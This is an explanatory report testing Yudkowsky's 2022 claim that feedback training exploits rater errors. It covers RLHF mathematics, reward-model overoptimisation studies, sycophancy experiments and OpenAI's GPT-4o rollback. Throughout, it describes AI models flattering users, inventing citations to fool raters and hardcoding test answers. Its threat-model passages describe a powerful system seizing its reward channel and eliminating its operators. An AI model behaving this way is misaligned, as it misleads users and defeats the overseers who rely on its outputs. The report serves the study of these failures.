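# Do sycophancy and reward hacking confirm the 2022 claim that feedback training exploits rater errors?

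## What did the 2022 list say about human feedback?

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of 43 numbered points on why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, to kill everyone. The list is titled *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on MIRI's site. MIRI's revised version, which Yudkowsky last updated on 21 May 2025, has a shorter ending but leaves the entries on human feedback unchanged.

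In item 20, the list's main entry on human feedback, Yudkowsky argues that the people who rate AI outputs make predictable mistakes, that a system which learns faithfully from their ratings also learns those mistakes, and that maximising the ratings perfectly would be fatal. Chatbots have since flattered their users and coding agents have cheated on their tests, but whether those failures confirm his argument depends on exactly what he claimed.

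Yudkowsky sets a low bar for safety in the preamble, where he does not ask for it to be perfect or provable. He would be satisfied with an AGI that carries out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He argues that nobody is on course to solve the problem in time and "on the first critical try", though he does not call it impossible in principle. The first critical try is the first time a system is powerful enough that a mistake leaves no second attempt.

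### How feedback training works

Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, does not produce an assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It fills in George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and stray fragments of web pages.

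Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a pretrained language model to answer questions. The classic recipe has three steps. First, they show the model good answers to many questions so that it learns to reply. Next, in the usual set-up, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, people read a query with two candidate answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

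Raters can be ordinary users as well as paid annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update in which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal. Once a reward model exists, no person has to look at most of the answers it scores. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, where training optimises the proxy so heavily that the score no longer reflects what the developer wanted. Developers usually keep the model close to its starting point to limit this.

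Human judgement is also only one part of the feedback now. OpenAI says it weighs together correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answer. Language models do some of the judging too, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The grader may be a person, a reward model, another language model or a piece of code.

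When an answer can be checked automatically, developers can replace the reward model with a function that returns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. In Lambert's examples, the function checks a sum of primes by looking for the number 77, and checks a short Fibonacci program by running it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. The score doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but a person still had to choose the three Fibonacci inputs, and the score covers only those. This method drove the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. A model may be trained with both a reward model and automatic checks before release.

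### Item 20, sentence by sentence

Item 20 is five sentences long. For clarity, this report splits its argument into four parts: error, transfer, exploitation and lethality. Yudkowsky doesn't separate them, and he gives them in a slightly different order.

He first describes human operators as "fallible, breakable, and manipulable", then makes the narrower claim that raters' errors are systematic, which he glosses as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Noise by itself is a mild problem. If each rater picks the worse of two answers one time in five, for unrelated reasons, the majority of a hundred raters will almost always be right. Systematic errors are more serious. If three raters in five prefer whichever answer is longer,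 a hundred raters will choose a padded wrong answer over a terse right one more reliably than a single rater would, and collecting more data makes the wrong verdict even more likely.

Preference data does contain biases of this sort. Lambert names verbosity and formatting habits, and considers them easier to detect and correct than subtler biases, which developers often don't think to address in their instructions for raters.

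In the third sentence, Yudkowsky writes that to learn a function faithfully from human feedback is to learn "an unfaithful description of human preferences". The learner faithfully matches what raters chose, which differs from what the developer hoped to pass on. He specifies that the errors are errors "from our external standpoint". The claim would be meaningless without some such standpoint, since a person who sincerely prefers a flattering answer has made no mistake about their own preference. To call that preference an error, one has to hold that the person wanted, or should have received, something else. Disagreement between raters raises the same difficulty, because two people who want different things from an answer may both be right.

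The starkest claim is in the fourth sentence. If you "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" what the operators' rewards refer to, "that kills them". The claim is conditional, and no actual training run meets the condition. The reasons for it are in the two preceding entries, items 18 and 19, rather than in the sentence itself.

The fifth sentence gives the explanation, which is most of the argument that training exploits rater errors. Yudkowsky calls it "a fact about the territory, not the map" that the best predictor of human answers also predicts human mistakes. The map is a set of beliefs and the territory is the world they describe. He argues that the raters' mistakes are part of what the learner has to predict, so a cleverer learner would not look past them to what the raters meant.

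Suppose a rater comparing two medical answers picks the accurate one unless the inaccurate one has more citations. A reward model that accounts for citations will predict this rater's choices better than one that predicts the accurate answer will always win. Training therefore favours the first model, which then gives high scores to inaccurate answers with many citations. Using a bigger network or more ratings only makes the model fit the rater's choices more closely. The problem is that the rater makes errors and the model is trained to predict the rater's choices rather than what is true.

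So far, the argument shows only that the scorer has blind spots. Another model learns to exploit them when it is trained to score highly, if answers that cause rater errors earn more than honest ones. Yudkowsky leaves this step implicit between "maximize" and the remark about higher scores. How strong the pressure towards such answers gets in practice is a question for the mathematics of reward models.

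The argument depends on the word "best". Actual reward models are finite and see limited data, so one might miss a rare human error and judge better than its raters in those cases. It might also make mistakes that no rater shares, such as giving top marks to a garbled string that any person would reject. Language models can exploit these mistakes too, and developers have to deal with them, but item 20 describes bad outputs that the raters themselves would approve.

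### Item 18 and the reward channel

In item 18, Yudkowsky makes a related point that people often merge with item 20. He argues that a reward signal is no "reliable perfect ground truth" about whether an action was good, because a system can also get high reward if it can "deceive, corrupt, or replace the human operators". His concern is that a sufficiently capable system can interfere at any point in the causal chain from an action, through people, to the recorded reward.

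The problem in item 20 can occur without any interference. Raters can follow their instructions and answer honestly, and their ratings will still carry errors into the model. Deception falls under both items, because an answer that creates a false belief in the rater exploits a human weakness (item 20) and also breaks the connection between the score and the facts (item 18). Replacing the rater or editing the stored score falls under item 18 only.

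Item 19 extends the point from human ratings to any function of rewards or sensory inputs, and it gives the missing reason for "that kills them". A powerful enough system that cared only about its rewards would do best to remove anyone who might interfere and keep control of "your reward button forever after", which would work far better than flattering the operators.

In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on a score does not by itself create a system that pursues the score. His example is human evolution, in which natural selection optimised for reproductive fitness but produced people who do not pursue it. He therefore did not predict that RLHF would yield a pure maximiser of ratings. In items 18 and 20 he says that even if someone succeeded in building one, that would be no comfort. A finding that today's models don't care about reward as such, or that some of them do, would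 therefore not count for or against item 20.

### What could count for or against it

Three kinds of failure supply most of the later evidence.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear when it is inaccurate or against their interests. For example, someone hoping for a yes asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the chatbot calls the plan inspired. OpenAI also counts validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy.

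Fooling raters makes wrong work more likely to pass as right. For example, a model that doesn't know the answer to a history question might invent a quotation from a plausible-sounding letter, and a rater with only three minutes to check the answer might accept it.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. In the Fibonacci exercise above, a program could skip the calculation and look up stored answers for the tested inputs, returning 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. It would pass every test but be useless for any other number. The term can include fooling a person who assigns the score, but the coding cases mostly involve automated tests.

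Sycophancy and reward hacking bear on different parts of item 20. The claim that raters make systematic errors concerns only the ratings, so it can be tested by comparing raters' choices with answers whose quality is known. It would be weakened if the errors were random and averaged out as more raters were added. Sycophancy is relevant to this claim if raters, and not just models, prefer agreeable falsehoods to unwelcome truths.

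To test whether raters' errors transfer to the models, one has to look at what the models learned. A reward model that scored the disputed answers correctly despite being trained on slanted ratings would be evidence against transfer. So would a language model that flattered just as much before feedback training as after, because the habit must then have come from somewhere else, such as its pretraining text.

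The exploitation claim makes a stronger prediction, that approved-but-wrong answers should become more common as optimisation pressure rises, or at least that approval should grow faster than quality. Rater-fooling is the most direct evidence for this. If heavier training on the same flawed ratings left the rate of fooling flat or lowered it, that would be the most direct evidence against it. Falling rates alone are harder to interpret. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though excessively discouraging replies had become slightly more common. If the raters' errors were still in the training signal and the model stopped exploiting them anyway, that is a problem for Yudkowsky's account. If the company removed the errors from the signal or added a penalty for flattery, his account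 and its milder rivals from 2022 would all predict the improvement.

Coding agents that game automated tests are less direct evidence. They show whether training leads a model to exploit gaps between the score and the intended goal, which is the general mechanism behind exploitation. But a test suite that checks three inputs has no human psychology, so it is debatable whether its gaps count as a human rater's systematic errors.

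Lethality is the hardest part of the claim to test. If a capable system clearly understood that it could seize control of its own ratings, had a real opportunity to do so and repeatedly left them alone, that would be some evidence against lethality. But Yudkowsky suggests in item 14 that some dangerous behaviour may first appear only once a system can actually defeat its creators. If he is right, a weaker model's restraint or flattery is only weak evidence about whether a stronger one would kill.

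## Why would training on biased ratings make a model exploit the bias?

The standard equations of feedback training show how a model learns to exploit its scorer's systematic errors, a step Yudkowsky doesn't explain in item 20. They also show when biased ratings do little harm.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise contests into scores. Each answer gets a number, its reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

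P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, the chance is 95%. The formula can also be inverted to calculate the reward gap from raters' choices. If a share p of raters prefer A, the gap r(A) − r(B) is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

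We can write the reward as r = q + b, where q is the quality of the answer and b is whatever raters add or subtract for other reasons. Suppose a user asks whether their proof is correct, and it isn't. A true, flat answer that points to the faulty step has quality 1 and no bias, so its reward is 1. A false, flattering answer that praises the proof has quality 0, but raters like the praise, which adds a bias of 1.5, so its reward is 1.5. The gap is 0.5 in favour of flattery, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so raters choose the flattering answer about 62% of the time. Without the bias, they would choose it about 27% of the time.

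Training can exploit a bias in ratings only if the bias favours some answers over others. If raters overrated every answer by the same amount, the excess would cancel when answers were compared. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about any proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Picking the top-scoring answer then does no damage, because the proxy still ranks the answers perfectly.

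### Why more ratings remove noise but not bias

As with raters who favour longer answers, collecting more ratings doesn't correct the bias. Using 10,000 raters instead of 100 would make the 62% figure more precise but no closer to 27%.

Careless ratings do less harm than biased ones. If 73% of raters with no taste for flattery prefer the true answer, and one in five raters chooses at random instead, the share choosing the true answer falls to about 68% and the learned reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. Random choices move the share towards 50% but never below it, so the true answer still gets the higher reward. The effect on reward models is also fairly small in practice. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when 25% of its training labels were randomly corrupted, compared with 0.843 with clean labels and 0.5 for guessing.

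Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a general version of the distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of ratings come from people whose preference has shifted by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ, however many ratings there are. They focus on the hypothesis that distressed annotators may favour emotionally validating answers, but the formula applies to any shared bias. In one of their examples, a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split to 53% and gives the favoured answer a reward advantage of about 0.12.

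If raters who share an employer or a schedule make correlated errors, the average shift stays the same but is harder to measure. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

### What training does with a small advantage

Training pushes a model towards high reward rather than towards matching the raters' proportions, so a 62% preference for flattery can produce a model that flatters more than 62% of the time.

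Training usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, by averaging log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. A smaller β penalises this movement less, so the optimisation pressure is stronger.

At the best trade-off, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't gain anything. The marginal value of putting probability on an answer is r − β log(new / old), less a constant, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

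new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β).

With two answers, dividing one probability by the other leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β).

If the starting model flatters 10% of the time, its odds of flattering are 1 to 9. At β = 1, the gap of 0.5 multiplies those odds by exp(0.5), about 1.65, and the trained model flatters 15.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by exp(5), about 148, and the trained model flatters 94% of the time, even though the raters are no more biased.

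Changing the size of the bias gives a fuller picture:

| Bias towards flattery | Raters who choose flattery | Trained model flatters, β = 1 | Trained model flatters, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 10.9% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 15.5% | 94% |

If the bias is below 1, the quality gap between the answers, training still reduces flattery, but by less than it would with clean ratings. If the bias is above 1, training increases flattery, and lowering β increases it further. With the bias at 1.5 and β at 0.1, training raises average reward from 1.05 to 1.47 but lowers average quality from 0.90 to 0.06.

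*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and shows that the optimum in effect raises the raters' preference shares to the power 1/β. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers that started out equally likely, then at β = 0.1 the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Even the advantage of 0.12 in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration multiplies the odds by 3.3 at β = 0.1 and by about 165,000 at β = 0.01.

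The trained model's behaviour also depends on the starting model. At β = 1, the trained model seldom flatters even though most raters prefer flattery, because the starting model seldom flattered. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this mismatch to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and finds that replacing KL divergence with other measures of distance doesn't remove the mismatch. This makes it harder to infer rater bias from a model's behaviour.

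### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

A real model can give many answers to a question, some more persuasive than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends the analysis to that case. It defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has signalled.

When a user is wrong about a question, the starting model's possible answers either agree with the user or correct them. Shapira and colleagues prove that training to the optimum increases agreement on that question exactly when the average of exp(r / β) is higher over the agreeing answers than over the correcting ones. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty; here it remains the penalty strength.) The size of the change also depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are. If it almost always corrects the user, there is little agreement to amplify.

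The test is simpler under weak optimisation pressure, where agreement grows if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The researchers trace that gap back to the raters. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these across all pairings. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, a positive average means the learned reward favours agreement. For the same conclusion to hold when the formula is only approximate, the bias has to be larger than the error in the fit.

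Training can reduce agreement even if raters prefer it in a bare majority of comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so very gentle training would reduce it.

More optimisation pressure does not always increase sycophancy, either. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers all score 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. If one correction in ten scores 3, training increases agreement at β = 2. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, it reduces agreement because the exponential gives so much weight to the few excellent corrections. This is awkward for a simple reading of item 20, on which harder optimisation should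 always bring out more of the raters' errors, because the effect depends on which kind of answer gets the very highest scores.

The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a separate model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

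That is good evidence that a biased reward leads to biased behaviour, but weaker evidence about the raters. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging style rather than to agreement. Correction also earned the higher reward on most of the questions.

They propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest λ that stops sycophancy from rising is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two group averages, or zero if that number is negative. They prove that this penalty changes the ordinary trained model as little as possible. In the proof example, λ is 0.5, which cancels flattery's advantage and holds the rate of flattery at 10% for any β. Holding it there is a modest goal, since unbiased ratings at β = 0.1 would almost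 have eliminated flattery. Matching that result would take the full 1.5.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. The penalty requires a detector that identifies answers agreeing with a user who is wrong, and they warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### The rise and fall of true quality

In the two-answer example, quality moves in only one direction. With many answers, training can first produce improvements that the scorer judges correctly, and only later reach answers that it misjudges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), four months after Yudkowsky's list.

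"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because measuring true quality with people would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models were trained on those labels. Language models were then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

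Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at 60,000.

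Gao and colleagues also explain why random error in the proxy can't cause the fall in true quality by itself. If the proxy equals true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, so quality still improves, but by less than the scores suggest. A fall requires something more like their example of length. Longer answers are better across the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

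Some of their results are mildly reassuring. Larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation, and a 6-billion-parameter language model exploited its proxy no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. A KL penalty helped less, because it acted like stopping early and didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model.

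The experiment in item 20 treated the gold model, which labelled the data for the proxies, as correct by definition. It therefore measured how far the proxies diverged from the gold model but not the gold model's own errors, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Later researchers have found the same curve in other set-ups. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to judge its answers against written criteria (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

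Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data is the limit, the gain therefore grows slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion. The trend with data persisted when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. But here too a large reward model replaced human raters, so the result concerns noise and scarce data rather than errors that people share.

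True quality doesn't always rise and then fall when a model is trained against an imperfect scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the outcome depends heavily on how common very large reward errors are. If they are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty can keep raising true quality. If they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can earn enormous reward while being no more useful than before training. The reward models they examined appeared to be of the first, safer kind.

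### What the mathematics leaves open

The equations allow biases other than 1.5. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". That is too strong, because a bias of 0.9 badly distorts the ratings, yet training on them still makes the model more honest. Whether real raters fall above or below the threshold has to be measured, and the answer may vary with the kind of question.

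The equations don't show that optimisation is strong, either, because they describe an ideal end point that real training runs don't reach. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers can stop when true quality starts to fall, provided they can detect the fall. Gao and colleagues could detect it because they had the gold model. A developer whose only check is another panel of the same raters would see approval rise and have no reason to stop.

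The largest step in the argument is from exploiting rater errors to killing the raters. Suppose a disastrous answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and every other answer earns the same reward. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 2.1 would make the disaster as likely as all the other answers combined, so the KL penalty is a weaker safeguard than the tiny starting probability suggests. But actual training can reinforce only the answers a model produces, and the model would probably never produce that one. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their scaling laws might break down for models that were. The equations would favour killing the raters only if the model could do it and it earned more reward than anything else the model could do. Yudkowsky argues in items 18 and 19 that it would, based on what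 a powerful system could do to its reward channel. The algebra of preference learning neither supports nor refutes that argument.

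## Does sycophancy come from raters' errors?

Rater errors explain sycophancy only if raters reward agreement even when it is wrong, reward models learn to do the same, and training against those reward models makes assistants flatter more than before. The evidence is weaker for each successive step. A serious rival explanation for the last step is that models already flatter people before anyone rates their answers.

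### How much assistants flatter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. The assistants' comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions were warmer if the user claimed to like the text and harsher if the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often gave way. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4, which did so least often, on 42%.

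Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2. The researchers also asked the assistants to analyze famous poems that they had credited to the wrong poets. The assistants could all name the right poet when asked directly, but they often repeated the user's mistake. The poems test sycophancy more clearly than the challenges do, because a user's doubt is sometimes good evidence that an answer was wrong.

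Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often newer models endorse what the user did. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025. On requests for personal advice, human replies that took a clear position endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. The models' rate was 47 points higher on average. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the version that *Science* published in March 2026, reports a gap of 49 points.

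Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models cleared the poster in 51% of them. Every correct verdict in this set was "at fault", so random guessing would also have cleared about half the posters. The advice result is stronger evidence that the models favour the user. All these rates describe models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

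### Do people prefer agreement to accuracy?

Sharma and colleagues studied what raters had rewarded using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression predicted the rater's choice from those labels alone and was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

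Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But even small preferences can matter after optimisation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, and at β = 0.1 that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 11.

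Raters also favored truthful answers in the same data. A flattering falsehood has only one of the two qualities they favored, so the regression doesn't show whether they would choose it over a truthful answer that doesn't flatter.

To set up that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write 4,096 replies agreeing with each one, and kept the reply that a reward model scored highest. Crowd workers compared it with a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. These workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more believable.

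This comes close to the error Yudkowsky describes. The workers' vanity wasn't involved, and they sometimes chose a falsehood because it was well argued and they didn't know the subject. But on the whole they picked the truth, even over a false answer selected from thousands of attempts for its persuasiveness. By the reasoning of the two-answer example, their bias was usually too small for training to increase flattery, and the danger was mostly in the hard cases.

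Users who rate replies to their own questions may be worse judges than independent raters, because when they ask about a belief they hold, agreement looks to them like a correct answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on these users' ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' ratings. They have not tested this, but several experiments show that users like to hear that they are right.

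Cheng and colleagues ran two such experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where outsiders had sided against them, then read a single AI reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. In both, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. The sycophantic replies also left them more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

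In the live experiment, however, the other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would rate such a harsh chatbot lower even if they had no particular liking for flattery.

Experiments with a middle option address this problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective chatbot lower on respect than an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with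 one of three chatbots. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. The third chatbot, which had no special instructions, had much the same effects as the validating one.

It is less clear that these users made a mistake. In the three-way choice, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Perhaps they wanted comfort. Cheng and colleagues' participants are a better example of error. They described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical one, so some of them took flattery for a neutral second opinion.

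Training can't distinguish the two cases, because a thumbs-up for comfort gives the same signal as a thumbs-up for bad advice the user believed. For an assistant that is supposed to be accurate, the developer's rules can provide the outside standard that item 20 requires.

### What reward models learned, and what training did with it

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 learned to favour agreement in some cases. Sharma and colleagues found that it scored the persuasive sycophantic reply above a plain correction for 95% of the misconceptions they tested. This figure overstates the problem, because the plain correction gave no explanation and the sycophantic reply may have scored higher only because it was fuller. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of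 the time.

Anthropic had trained this reward model partly on AI judgements of harmlessness, so not all its quirks come from people. But its human data concerned helpfulness, the quality at issue here, and overlapped with the pairs in the regression. The result also fits the later finding by Shapira and colleagues that public reward models favour agreement on a large minority of factual questions.

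Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues first used best-of-n sampling, with up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Picking from more answers made the chosen ones less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, the model repeated such misattributions more often and slanted its feedback more towards what the user liked.

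The same reward model lowered one form of sycophancy under best-of-n sampling and raised it under reinforcement learning. The researchers did not establish why. Both results are mathematically possible, because whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which answers the starting model produces and which prompts the developer trains on. The two procedures differed in both respects.

The third test used a model instructed to be sycophantic. Choosing the best of up to 4,096 answers with the Claude 2 reward model made the results more truthful. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% under an ideal scorer that always preferred truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues also added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers, and the same reward model then selected less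 sycophantic replies. The reward model evidently had some information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

These results suggest a more limited role for rater error than the one described in item 20. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. A reward model that strongly penalised flattery should have removed this sycophancy, but the one used did not. Rater bias can therefore sustain a behaviour without having created it or increasing it much.

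Another study, by Shapira and colleagues, found some evidence of an increase in sycophancy. The model they tested agreed with users' false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning on a learned reward than before it. This is the result one would expect from item 20, but it comes from a single pair of checkpoints.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest thing to a natural experiment on item 20 happened when OpenAI changed the feedback it used to train GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The model's behaviour changed noticeably, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

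The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public explanations, the same week. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second explanation, dated 2 May, described the update as a combination of several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of the changes was the additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

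OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to their approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it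 soon called wrong.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it relied partly on the same clicks as the new training signal. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will also do well in a test that counts them.

The episode fits item 20 unusually well for three reasons. The raters were users judging replies to their own messages, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues suspect is most prone to bias. In a live product, these users approved of replies that the developer did not intend. OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour also already discouraged sycophancy, which provides an outside standard for calling the result an error.

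But the rollback removed the memory and data changes along with the thumbs signal, so the recovery can't show which of them mattered. Neither explanation includes a sycophancy score for the versions before and after, or for a version without the thumbs signal. OpenAI's account of the cause is a hedged judgement by people who could see the training run.

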